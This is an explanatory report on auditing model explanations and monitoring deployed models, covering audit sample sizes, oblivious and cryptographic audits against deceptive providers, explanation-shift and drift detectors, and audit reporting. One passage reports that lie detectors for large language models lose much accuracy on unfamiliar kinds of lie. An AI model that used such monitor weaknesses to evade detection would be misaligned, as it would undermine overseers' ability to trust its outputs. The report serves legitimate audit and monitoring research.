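The auditor chooses a threshold γ for acceptable loss, then estimates the share of explanations whose loss exceeds it. The difficulty of this estimate depends on the locality λ, the share of the population in the smallest region. If a region covers 5% of applicants, a set of 1,000 letters will include about 50 people from it. If it covers one applicant in a million, the set will probably include only the person who received the explanation, and the auditor cannot tell from that one case whether the rule holds for anyone else.

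Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a method that needs at most about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here ε₂ is the permitted error in the estimated share, and ε₁ is the permitted relative error in the threshold. They also prove that no method can do much better in general. If an auditor has far fewer than 1/λ cases, there is always some model and some set of explanations for which her estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. This holds even when the explanations are as simple as anchors. Both bounds therefore grow roughly as 1/λ.

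A constructed dataset with points on three concentric spheres shows how small λ can get. The model puts the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. A linear rule for a point on the outer sphere is accurate only if its region is small enough for the spheres to look almost flat. With d features, any such rule either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 10 features, that limit is about one case in 20,000. With 20 features, it is about one in 1.2 billion, so an auditor would have to collect over a billion cases before she could expect to see another one in the region.

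The spheres are difficult because the model's boundary curves in every direction. Having many features is not enough to cause this problem. For a linear credit model with 20 features, one linear rule is correct for everybody, so the region can include the whole population and λ can equal 1. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect images to be as difficult as the spheres, but they consider anchors useful and possible to audit for tables with few features.

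The theorems do not cover Shapley values, which specify neither a region nor a rule for the people in it. Shapley values are still no easier to check, because no other customer's decision can contradict them.

An explanation must pass the check to be trusted, but passing is not enough. For example, the rule "anyone with wages of exactly 40 and savings of exactly 35 is refused" has a loss of zero but is useless. The check also does not show whether a correct rule draws attention away from a more important fact about the model.

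Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg correctly conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that a model is trustworthy, but such groups can still catch some false explanations. If the bank tells one member in a letter that it approves everyone with wages above 50, but refuses another member with wages of 55, their two letters disprove the rule.

### What would more access buy?

An auditor who can choose her own queries avoids much of this difficulty. Even if a rule covers very few real applicants, she can make up 740 who fit it and estimate how often the rule holds to within five percentage points. Because these applicants are made up, her result is a fair test of whether the bank has misdescribed its model, but it doesn't show how often the rule fails for actual customers.

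Each further kind of access lets her check something else:

| What the auditor gets | What she can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions with explanations | Whether the explanations contradict other decisions | Any rule whose region contains no one else |
| Answers to her own queries | Counterfactuals, and rules for cases she makes up | Whether the answers come from the model in use |
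| The weights and reference data | Whether the stated method produces the supplied explanation | Whether customers face the same model |
| Training data and code | Whether training produces this model | Why the bank chose it over others |
| A plan for choosing the model, registered in advance | Whether the bank followed the plan | Whether the plan was sensible |
| A cryptographic proof | Whether the explanation came from the model to which the bank committed | Whether the model is fair and the method suitable |

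An auditor with query access can make false answers easier to catch by hiding which cases she is examining. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the provider first records decisions for a large set of candidate cases. The auditor then uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique, to collect the answers for a subset without revealing which cases it contains. She includes some verification cases, whose true answers she already knows. If a share s of the answers is false and the provider can't recognise the verification cases, checking k of them exposes at least one false answer with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. For s = 5% and k = 20, this is 64%.

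Hiding the subset often roughly doubled the calculated chance of detection. With 50 verification cases, the chance rose from 68% to 90% in an audit of COMPAS data by race, and from 20% to 36% in an audit of credit card data by gender. In a hate-speech dataset whose smallest language group made up 8% of the cases, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%. The protocol also gives little assurance if the candidate cases do not resemble the people the model is used on. Godinot and colleagues applied it to decisions, not explanations, but an auditor could try to extend it by using explanations from real customers' letters as verification cases.

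In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how the value of access depends on the task. They trained small neural networks to audit other small networks. One task was to detect whether a provider had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. With only yes-or-no predictions, the auditors' AUC stayed at about 0.50, or chance, however much data or computing power they had. Access to the raw score raised AUC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and the first hidden layer added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing.

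In another task, the auditors had to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. Access to the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while additional queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor networks were reasonably large. A regulator who wants to measure unequal treatment might therefore do better to negotiate for more queries than for access to the model's internals.

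Goyal and colleagues also tested lie detectors for four large language models. A detector with access to one of the model's hidden layers and 100 transcripts did slightly better, on average, than one with 3,000 transcripts but no such access (0.92 against 0.90). Even with all the available data and access, average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on types of lie absent from training. An auditor therefore can't assume such a detector will recognise a new kind of false explanation.

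An auditor with full access to the weights doesn't need some of these tools. If she suspects a swapped answer, she can run the case herself and compare. If she also has the reference data, she can recompute the SHAP values. For neural networks, *Verified SHAP* (2026) shows how to calculate them exactly or find bounds that are certain to contain them. If the bank's figure for wages falls outside the bounds, it is wrong. She would still have to compare the model's output with some real customers' decisions to make sure that the bank gave her the model it uses.

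An auditor who has the model's weights still needs data about people. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate the average decision in a region around each case, which an auditor must do to check an anchor. It proves that this can require a large sample even if she knows the model completely, because she still has to learn which people occur in each region. It also adds support for Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's conclusion that an audit needs a lot of data when there are many small, separate regions.

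According to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh et al., 2026), documentation and queries can't show whether a provider altered a model after training, but an auditor can find out by retraining it with the original data and code. Even then, she can't tell whether the provider trained many equally accurate models and kept the one with the most convenient results. That choice can also affect explanations, since retrained models can rank features differently. To detect it, she needs a plan that the provider registered before training them, which none of the regulated sectors in the paper's review requires. Chou and colleagues recommend that firms keep dated versions of models that change often, so that an auditor can assess a disputed decision using the version that made it.

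### Proof without disclosure

A bank may refuse to hand over its model's weights because they are a trade secret. Even the single counterfactual that is enough to audit a linear model reveals the ratios between all its weights. Cryptography can provide some assurance without disclosing the model. The bank publishes a commitment, a short code that binds it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it did a calculation correctly while keeping the weights secret.

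In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built such a system for LIME. The customer receives the decision, the explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model. For neural networks with two layers of 16 units, the bank needed at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and the customer needed 0.12 seconds to check it. Both parties contribute to the random number that sets which altered copies LIME uses, so the bank can't try different random samples and keep the most flattering result.

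The proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly, but not that LIME described the model well. As the refused applicant's case showed, LIME can miss every influence when all the altered copies get the same decision, and the bank could still prove that it had computed that result correctly. *ExpProof* includes a variant that avoids this problem by searching for a nearby case with the opposite decision and then explaining the model there. This variant took 4.85 minutes per proof, compared with 1.17 for the corresponding version of ordinary LIME.

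The proof also doesn't show that the committed model is fair or that the bank trained it properly. *ZKBoost* (2026) partly closes this gap by letting a provider prove that it trained an XGBoost model, a common type, on a dataset it had committed to, without revealing the model or the data. The auditor still has to test how the model behaves. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a cryptographic certificate for a known audit dataset may not hold for new data, so she should use new test cases independent of the model and its training data.

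Proofs for language models require much more computation. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that an existing system took 147.7 seconds to prove that a model had produced 64 tokens, on a machine with 192 processor cores. Generating the tokens took less than a tenth of a second. For a model that reads loan letters, LIME would require the model's output for hundreds of altered versions of each letter, and the bank would have to prove every output. Letting an auditor run the weights under a confidentiality agreement would take far less computation.

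## Can explanations show that a deployed model's behaviour has changed?

A recomputed SHAP value or a cryptographic proof shows what a model did on the day of the check. A monitoring team has to find out whether the result still holds months later. To check only whether somebody has altered the model, the team doesn't need explanations. It can resubmit the same few hundred old applications every month and compare the scores. But an unaltered model can also get worse because different people apply or the economy changes, and resubmitting old applications can't reveal that.

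### Monitoring without outcomes

A team can check a deployed model by comparing its predictions with actual outcomes, or labels, but these come late. Google Cloud notes that labels in fraud detection and credit lending may lag by days, weeks or months, and that its engineers monitor inputs and feature attributions in the meantime. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, distinguishes monitoring before predictions reach users, when no labels exist, from monitoring afterwards, when the team can often collect them. Even then, a bank's labels are incomplete because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

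The two kinds of change that matter most here are covariate shift and concept shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, for instance because more low earners apply for credit. In a concept shift, the true relation between inputs and outcomes changes. During a recession, for example, people with the same wages and savings as last year's customers may default more often.

### The explanation shift detector

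In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) propose a detector for changes in the distribution of a model's explanations between old and new data.

1. Train the model on old data, and set aside some old cases that it has not seen.
2. Calculate Shapley attributions for the set-aside cases and for the new cases.
3. Put all the attributions in one table and mark each row as old or new.
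4. Train a second classifier, such as a logistic regression, on part of the table to tell old rows from new ones.
5. Measure its AUC on the remaining rows. A value near 0.5 means that the classifier can't tell them apart, and the detector reports no change.
6. If the AUC is clearly higher, inspect the classifier's coefficients to see which features' attributions differ.

How close the AUC should be to 0.5 when nothing has changed depends on the sample size. With 100 old and 100 new rows in step 5, chance will usually give an AUC between 0.42 and 0.58. With 25,000 of each, the range shrinks to about 0.495 to 0.505. When two attributions rise and fall together, the classifier can put most of its weight on either, so its coefficients should be interpreted with care.

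The detector would add little for the linear credit model. The model's marginal attributions are the inputs shifted and rescaled, so a logistic regression would separate old and new applicants as well from their wages and savings as from the attributions. The detector is more useful when a model ignores some features or combines them in complicated ways.

### Inputs, predictions or explanations?

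Mougan and colleagues compared the three signals on artificial data, with 50,000 rows in each sample. In one experiment, the outcome was the product of two features plus noise. The features were independent in the old data and had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data, but each feature's own distribution stayed the same. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, detected no change in either feature (p = 0.33 and 0.60) but detected a change in the attributions of both (p below 10⁻¹⁴⁷).

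If the model has learned the product and the absent values come from the old data by the marginal rule, each feature's attribution is half the product. The correlation raises the average product from 0 to 0.2, so each average attribution rises from 0 to 0.1. The average prediction also rises from 0 to 0.2, so a team watching only predictions could have noticed the change too. Mougan and colleagues list prediction monitoring as passing this test.

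Attributions did better when the researchers added a third, unchanged feature to the outcome. The detector was more sensitive than a classifier that received only the predictions, probably because the third feature's random variation hid part of the change in the total. The coefficients also correctly identified the two changed features and were close to zero for the third.

In another experiment, a feature unrelated to the outcome increased by one standard deviation. The input test raised an alarm, but the predictions and attributions showed no change.

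The last test is the best argument for using attributions over predictions. The model adds two features. In the old data, the first lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2, and in the new data these ranges swap. The sum lies between 1 and 3 both times and clusters around 2. The paper mistakenly gives the sum as uniform between 0 and 3, but it is right that the two distributions are identical. With the old data as the reference, the first feature's average attribution rises from 0 to 1 and the second's falls from 0 to −1. Similarly, if new applicants to the credit model earned 20 less and had 50 more in savings, the average score would stay the same, but the average attribution for wages would fall by 33 points and the one for savings would rise by 33.

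The table adds concept shift to these three cases.

| What changes | Tests of single inputs | Predictions | Attributions, old reference | Should accuracy fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feature the model ignores | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No |
| The correlation between two features | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm | No |
| Two features, with effects that cancel | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm | No, for a linear model |
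| How inputs relate to outcomes | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Yes |

In the first three rows, the rule linking inputs to outcomes stays the same, so a model that has learned that rule should remain accurate. Attributions track changes that affect the model's calculations, but these changes aren't necessarily harmful.

The researchers also tried the detector on US census data. They trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether a person's commute took more than 20 minutes, then applied it to 2018 data from every state and Puerto Rico. The detector's AUC was lowest for California, where only the year had changed, and highest for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most. This ordering is plausible, but the census survey has a separate citizenship code for people born in Puerto Rico, so the detector may have responded mainly to the coding. The researchers measured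 how much the explanations differed but did not check whether the model predicted less accurately where the AUC was high.

### Why is a tiny p-value weak evidence of harm?

For two samples of n rows each, the p-value in the product test is roughly

p ≈ exp(−nD²)

where D is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵² with 50,000 rows corresponds to a gap of about 8 percentage points. The same gap would give p = 0.03 with 500 rows and p = 0.5 with 100. At 50,000 rows, a gap of 0.8 points is already enough for p = 0.05.

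A large bank could therefore get a "significant" result every month from differences too small to affect any decision. The p-value measures how likely chance alone would be to produce a gap at least this large. The team should judge the size of the change by D, the AUC or the average attribution in score points. Neither these figures nor the p-value measures lost accuracy.

### Should the team refresh the reference data?

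The choice of reference data can make an explanation shift disappear. Suppose the model is f(x) = 2x and the average of x rises from 5 to 8. Each attribution is 2 × (x − reference mean) by the linear formula.

- With the old reference, the average attribution rises from 2 × (5 − 5) = 0 to 2 × (8 − 5) = 6.
- With a reference refreshed from the new data, it is 2 × (8 − 8) = 0, as before.

Mougan and colleagues prove that two cases with different predictions must have different attributions, provided the same reference average is subtracted from both predictions. A change in predictions therefore always appears in the attributions if the reference data stay fixed. A team that updates its reference data every month could miss a rise in the average prediction from 10 to 16, even though a plain chart of average scores would show it. The team should keep a fixed reference for monitoring, even if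 it uses a recent one to explain decisions to customers.

The team must also decide which earlier attributions to compare the new ones with. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* distinguishes "skew", a deviation from the training data, from "drift", a change over time in production. If the average of x rose steadily from 5 to 8 over a year, the average attribution would change by only 0.5 each month. Comparing each month with the one before might never raise an alarm, while comparing with the training data would eventually show the full change of 6.

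### Changes that no explanation can show

The calculation of an attribution doesn't use outcomes. If a recession makes customers with the same wages and savings more likely to default, every attribution will stay the same, and the detector's AUC will stay near 0.5 while the bank loses money. A larger sample or a better explanation method can't change this. Mougan and colleagues accept that their method can't detect concept shift or predict a loss of accuracy.

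Other monitors that work without labels have much the same problem. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) altered the link between a feature about interference with work and the outcome of whether a person had treatment. The classifier became substantially worse, but none of the standard monitors tested detected the change reliably. There were some alerts, but they also occurred before the change and did not become more common as it grew.

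### Which shifted feature is doing the damage?

After an alarm, the team needs to know what to repair. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) presents XPE, a four-step method that attributes the estimated change in performance, rather than the prediction, to the features that shifted.

1. Pair each new case with a similar old case, keeping the total distance over all pairs as small as possible. This is known as optimal transport.
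2. Assume that the new case has the same outcome as its old partner.
3. Change some of the new case's features back to the partner's values, run the model and calculate its error.
4. Do this for different sets of features, and use the Shapley rule to divide the change in error among them.

Suppose a redesigned form records monthly wages where the model expects yearly ones. The model's scores fall sharply, although the applicants are as creditworthy as before. Replacing their wages with the partners' values would remove most of the error, so XPE would single out wages.

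Decker and colleagues compared XPE with a form of attribution monitoring that measures how much each feature's ordinary attribution differs between paired cases. They altered images in eight ways, such as adding fog or dots, then restored groups of pixels and checked how well each method's scores correlated with the resulting recovery in performance. Averaged over the eight alterations, the correlation on four image datasets was between 0.54 and 0.72 for XPE and between 0.03 and 0.16 for attribution monitoring. A third approach, which counted only important features that had shifted, did no better than attribution monitoring.

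The test favours XPE because it measures almost exactly what XPE calculates, using true outcomes and partners instead of estimated ones. Even so, correlations this close to zero are a bad result for attribution monitoring, because a large change in a pixel's attribution barely helped predict whether that pixel was responsible for the errors.

XPE depends on the assumption in step 2. If the shift changes the probabilities of the outcomes by at most ε, and errors are on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated error is within 2ε of the true one. The assumption is reasonable for damaged images, because dirt on a camera lens does not turn a handwritten 4 into a 9. It would also hold for the redesigned form. But in a recession, XPE would assign new applicants the repayment records of people who borrowed in better times, so it would underestimate the rise in the model's error.

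### What does a commercial monitor check?

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has sold attribution monitoring as part of a product called SageMaker Clarify. According to AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, the product compares the ranking of features in the training data with the ranking in live data, using a score called NDCG:

NDCG = [ Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ] ÷ [ Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ]

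Here fᵢ and f′ᵢ are the features in place i of the training and live rankings, respectively, and a is a feature's attribution in the training data. A score of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and a score below 0.90 raises an alert.

In the documentation's example, a college admissions model has training attributions of 0.70 for SAT score, 0.50 for grade average and 0.05 for class rank. In live data, the ranking of the three features reverses. The score's numerator is 0.05 + 0.32 + 0.35 = 0.72 and its denominator is 0.70 + 0.32 + 0.03 = 1.04 (the terms shown are rounded), so the score is 0.72 / 1.04 = 0.69.

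The weighting is useful because two nearly tied features can swap places without much effect on the score. But the formula doesn't use the size of the live attributions. If all three fell to a tenth of their former values, the score would still be 1. If only the SAT score and the grade average swapped places, the formula would give 0.93, and the college would get no alert even though a different feature now ranked first.

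An alert also contains little information. AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* shows that each entry gives one overall score and names no feature. (The sample message says the drift "exceeds threshold 0.9" when the score is 0.76, so a new user could easily misread it.)

AWS's *Clarify availability change* announces that Clarify closed to new customers on 30 July 2026 and suggests running the SHAP library on a schedule instead. The replacement templates in AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* mostly monitor inputs. By default, one template alerts when more than 30% of features have drifted, and another when more than 5% have. Customers can change both thresholds, and a bank should, because neither is based on the cost of a wrong loan. A separate alert for accuracy below 0.80 works only once outcomes are available.

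### Do the alarms predict a loss of accuracy?

Evaluations from 2026 suggest that feature rankings are a poor guide to whether a model's behaviour has changed. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added noise to test data for two types of tree-based model and compared SHAP rankings before and after. On an artificial dataset, the noise cut a random forest's AUC from 0.95 to 0.85, but its top five features stayed in the same order. The AWS score would probably have stayed close to 1.

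The paper also shifted age and race in the COMPAS data. The false positive rate rose from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the privileged group, yet age was not among the top five SHAP features before or after the shift. The paper rightly treats this as evidence that an auditor who relied on SHAP would miss discrimination. But accuracy fell by only about four points in each group, so the model must also have flagged more of the people who did reoffend, and the total share of people it flagged must have risen sharply. An auditor could have detected that increase by counting the flags, without labels or explanations.

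Zafar and colleagues combine SHAP rankings with three other signals and raise an alarm if any of them changes. The combined alarm went off in all 22 tests, including one in which the model's AUC did not change. Every test involved drift, so the experiment can't show how often the alarm would go off without it. One of the signals comes from a small decision tree retrained on the new data, and such trees can change a lot even between two samples from the same source.

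Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, found that feature rankings stayed stable in real data on payment fraud. Over four successive periods, the rankings of neighbouring periods had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.83, even though the model, a detector of unusual transactions, performed worse. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed frauds and false alarms, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Part of the fall may reflect rarer fraud, which tends to lower this score. A second model, trained on known frauds, showed no significant loss over the same periods. The study used a different measure for that model, but the contrast suggests that the same input shift can harm one model and leave another unaffected.

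Faithfulness also declined. When Ozechi replaced a transaction's five most important features with typical values, the detector's score changed by 9% less in the last period than in the first. A team that checks only whether the feature rankings are stable would miss this decline.

### Can an alarm come before the harm?

In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) report a more favourable result for models that classify graphs, which are networks of linked points such as payments. They asked whether explanations change early enough to be a warning. Suppose a model can recognise fraud from either of two patterns of links, and one of them slowly disappears. The predictions stay correct as long as the other pattern remains, but the explanations shift towards it at once, so the team will have had a warning if that pattern later disappears too.

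They ran 30 simulations for each type of change. Each model gave a set of possible answers that was supposed to include the right one 90% of the time, and they counted harm as starting when the sets included it less often than that. The table shows the results for their main signal, a drop in the importance of the links the model had relied on.

| Change in the network | Median timing of the alarm |
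|---|---|
| One pattern gradually thins out | 9 steps before the harm |
| Points in one pattern gradually disappear | 13 steps before |
| The same, with irrelevant new links | 8 steps before |
| Links gradually reroute through new points | 14 steps after |
| Both patterns collapse suddenly | 1 step after |
| Harmless new links | No alarm in 30 runs |
| More background links, harmful in all 30 runs | No alarm in 30 runs |

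Szandala and Raczkowski then added a second signal, which measures how importance is spread over different types of link. With both signals, the alarm for rerouting came 8.5 steps before the harm, and the alarm for background links went off in 29 runs. Adding the second signal also caused one false alarm in ten fresh runs of the harmless change. Early warning depended on the model having a second pattern to rely on. For models without one, the alarm typically came after the harm had begun.

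On real Bitcoin transactions with a planted gradual drift, the main signal gave a warning in all 15 runs, a median of 27 steps ahead, and gave no false alarms in 15 runs without drift. The same data contain one real harmful event, the sudden closure of a darknet market, and no alarm came before it in any run. The researchers had predicted six of the simulated results and were right about five, which makes their account of when warnings occur more credible. Nobody has yet shown such a warning for naturally occurring gradual harm in this kind of data.

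### How many false alarms?

Few of these studies measure what a team would face day to day. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring without any drift. One method used a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and raised an alarm when its AUC was 0.6 or more. This is the explanation shift detector applied to inputs instead of attributions. It raised false alarms on an average of 3 days out of 30 with 50 cases a day, 1 day with 100, and almost none with 250 or more. Stricter thresholds miss more drift, and the same classifier detected real drift on at most 46% of the days. The Population Stability Index, which is popular in credit scoring, raised false alarms on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, and on fewer than two with 200.

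Testing features one by one also increases the risk of false alarms. With 14 independent features, each tested at the 5% level, at least one false alarm would occur on about half of all days. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Singh reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms but caused the tests to miss drift. The paper's detailed tables don't support this claim, because they give identical counts with and without the correction.

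Some newer methods try to raise an alarm only when accuracy is likely to fall, which is a better target than a change in explanations. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that provably resists alarms for harmless shifts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines harm as an excessive rise in the model's expected error and limits the rate of false alarms. However, the detector in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) did best in that paper's comparison and still reacted to some harmless shifts, which the paper describes as a realistic limit for a monitor without labels.

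A bank can also obtain some of the missing labels by lending to a small random sample of applicants who fall just below the cut-off and recording whether they repay. Some of these loans would go bad, but 200 outcomes would be enough to estimate the group's default rate to within about seven percentage points.

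## What must an audit report state for its explanations to count as evidence?

Readers of an audit report usually can't query the model or collect new outcomes, so they have to judge the auditor's conclusion from what she wrote. If she wrote only that "SHAP ranks wages first", they can't tell which customers she compared the applicant with, whether another run would give the same ranking, or whether the bank has since replaced the model.

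### Ten things to state

1. The audit question and the rule for answering it, fixed before the auditor sees any results, because otherwise she can pick whichever comparison suits her.
2. The model version, the date and the auditor's access, because the bank may change the model and because a limited set of queries can miss a rare rule.
3. The reference data and why they fit the question, because a different comparison can turn an applicant's strong point into a weak one.
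4. The cases examined, how the auditor chose them, and separate results for the groups that matter, because opposite effects can cancel in an average.
5. The method, its variant and the software, because "SHAP values" can be marginal or conditional.
6. The random seeds, the number of repeated runs and the spread of the results, because the leading feature can change from run to run.
7. The results under other choices that a competent analyst might have made, because a finding may depend on one of those choices.
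8. The method's results on models known to have the fault and models known to lack it, because some methods highlight a suspicious input whether or not the model uses it.
9. A direct test of the model's behaviour for every finding, because readers can accept a changed decision as evidence even if they distrust the explanation method.
10. A sentence on what the audit does not show, because readers may take silence for a clean result.

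The provider can also influence the explanation through its choice of model. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) describes "explanation hackability", the freedom to choose among almost equally accurate models according to which features they rank highest. For each feature, the paper calculates the share of these models that rank it among the most important few, then takes the largest share. If no feature is in the top three of more than 60 out of 100 such models, the provider can take any feature it would rather not discuss and find at least 40 models that rank it lower. The auditor should therefore ask how the provider chose its model and record the answer.

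Fixing the question in advance could prevent an auditor from following up a surprise. To avoid this, she can explore half of the applications freely, write down what she suspects, and test it on the other half. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for stricter statistics in explanation research but exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

When two methods disagree, the auditor should find out why before she reports the finding as unstable. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their reference data and how they treat absent features, and finally measuring each method's approximation error. A disagreement counts as substantive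 only if it remains after these steps. Mahale's filability rule, which requires a set share of analyses to agree, is one way to decide how much disagreement to accept.

### Training data or current applicants?

Woźnica and colleagues recommend using the training data for audits. Besides their link to the model, these data have the practical advantage that the bank fixed them before the audit began, so neither side can adjust them to improve the result.

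However, the training data describe past borrowers. Suppose that average wages are 30 in the training data but 45 among this year's applicants. The refused applicant's wages of 40 then add 16.7 points to her score relative to the training data but subtract 8.3 points relative to current applicants. An auditor who reported only the positive figure would mislead readers about how she compares with current applicants.

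Ideally, the auditor would report both figures and explain the difference. She can also use a subgroup of the training data as reference data, such as customers who repaid, when the question calls for one. If the finding concerns how the model treats people today, she should explain predictions for current applicants, whichever reference data she uses.

### Controls with known answers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper gives a similar example with BERT, a language model, whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. A simple classifier could still use the model's activations to predict,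 to some extent, whether sentences from film reviews were positive.

The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of a model. If the real model gives a stronger result than each of 20 randomised versions, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%. The paper acknowledges that this is a low bar. Passing the test shows that the result depends on what the model learned, but not that the explanation describes it correctly.

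The planted-fault experiments used a more demanding control, models whose faults the researchers knew. An auditor who can only query the bank's model for scores can't retrain it, but she can build such controls around it. Suppose she suspects that the model penalises the old application form. Her software can overwrite the form version with the same value in every query, so that the combined system can't use it. To make a faulty control, she can have the software also subtract 20 points from the score whenever the original application was on the old form.

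If 30% of the reference customers used the old form, the correct marginal Shapley value for an applicant who used it is zero in the clean control and −20 × (1 − 0.3) = −14 points in the faulty one. If the method gives −14 in both, its result for the bank's real model is worthless as evidence. Conditional attribution can give the form version a nonzero value even in the clean control, so the auditor has to calculate the correct value for the variant she uses. Real faults are often more complicated than a fixed penalty, and a method that passes this test may still miss them.

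### A checklist for feature attributions

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for research that uses attributions, and illustrate it with a short report on a credit-risk model.

| Item | What to report | In the credit example |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model, training context and the output explained | Boosted trees, probability of default for one record |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, and any grouping or rescaling for display | 14 columns |
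| R3 | Reference data | 1,000 cases from the training data |
| R4 | What it means for a feature to be absent | Marginal rule |
| R5 | How the method goes through the sets of features | TreeSHAP, an exact algorithm for tree models |
| R6 | Which mathematical guarantees hold and which do not | Seven that hold, including that attributions add up |
| R7 | Approximation, random seeds and uncertainty | Exact, "no sampling error" |
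| R8 | A check that attributions change when the model or its training labels are randomised | Passed, with similarity below 0.1 |
| R9 | One measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| R10 | Known weaknesses that apply | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The example shows that a report can be short, but also that an auditor could fill in every line and still leave readers uninformed. The calculation in R7 is exact only for the 1,000 reference cases used. If these are a random sample, another 1,000 would give somewhat different attributions. The example doesn't include the measure of stability that R9 requires.

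The infidelity figure is hard to interpret without a scale. Infidelity is the average squared error when the attributions are used to predict how small disturbances to the input will change the output. If the predicted probability of default typically changes by 0.1, always guessing "no change" would give an infidelity of about 0.01. A score of 0.012 would then be slightly worse than having no explanation.

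Sarpong and Commey wrote the checklist for researchers, so it leaves out several things that auditors also need: the decision rule, the auditor's access, how the auditor selected cases, and a direct test of the finding. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

### Signed records

A report that names a model version and a date is only as reliable as the bank's records. Several recent systems make it hard to alter such records unnoticed. Most rely on hashes, short codes that change if the underlying data changes. The software builds a Merkle tree by hashing each record, combining the hashes in groups, hashing each group, and continuing until a single code remains. If the bank gives this final code to a regulator every day, it can't later rewrite a record without causing a mismatch.

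*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) applies this to credit decisions. For each decision, the lender signs a packet that contains the inputs, the prediction, the attributions, a counterfactual explanation, the time and the model's identifier. The packet also contains the hash of a causal diagram, published in advance. In the diagram, the lender declares the paths through which a characteristic such as gender may acceptably influence a decision. The prototype produced about 4,100 packets a second. According to the paper, an auditor needs about three hashes to confirm that a packet belongs to a log of 10,000. But the tree it describes has 32 branches at each of three levels, so she would need up to 93 hashes, which is still only about three kilobytes.

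The same paper shows that a perfect record can prove little. In one simulation, the model discriminated directly by gender. The paper measured harm as the share of applicants whose decision would change if gender changed along the forbidden paths, which was 43%. When the diagram left out the direct path, the measure fell to 1.2%, under the 5% compliance threshold, and every signature would still have been valid. The system also assumes an honest issuer.

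Other proposals deal with different parts of the record:

- *AuditWeave* (2026) links each conclusion to the documents, data transformations and model outputs behind it, so that a reviewer can start from one claim and work backwards.
- *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) runs the model in a protected part of the processor. Outsiders can then verify that the approved model and instructions were loaded, that nobody changed the output, and that the record existed before the dispute.
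- *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) concerns the moment at which software confirms that it has saved a decision record, and whether the record can be recovered afterwards. It points out that tamper-evident logs are older than current AI systems and describes its own contribution as a local evidence mechanism.

Auditors can use the basic technique without any of these systems. If an auditor sends the hash of her plan to the regulator before she starts, she can later prove that she did not change the question to fit the results.

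### Who already asks for this information?

Official rules provide little detail on what an audit report must state about its explanations. Verma and colleagues note that the EU AI Act treats explainability as important but gives no specific techniques for achieving it in audits. General assurance standards require auditors to base their conclusions on sufficient and appropriate evidence, but do not specify what would make a SHAP ranking sufficient.

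*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting template for AI evaluations in general. It covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed the work. The auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. One useful entry is a condition under which the findings expire, such as substantial retraining of the model.

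Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive). Reporting on access averaged 0.35, and reporting on how auditors were selected and paid averaged 0.15. Thirteen reports contained nothing about access, 17 contained nothing about selection and payment, and none covered either topic comprehensively. These scores measure disclosure, so a low score does not mean the evaluation itself was poor.

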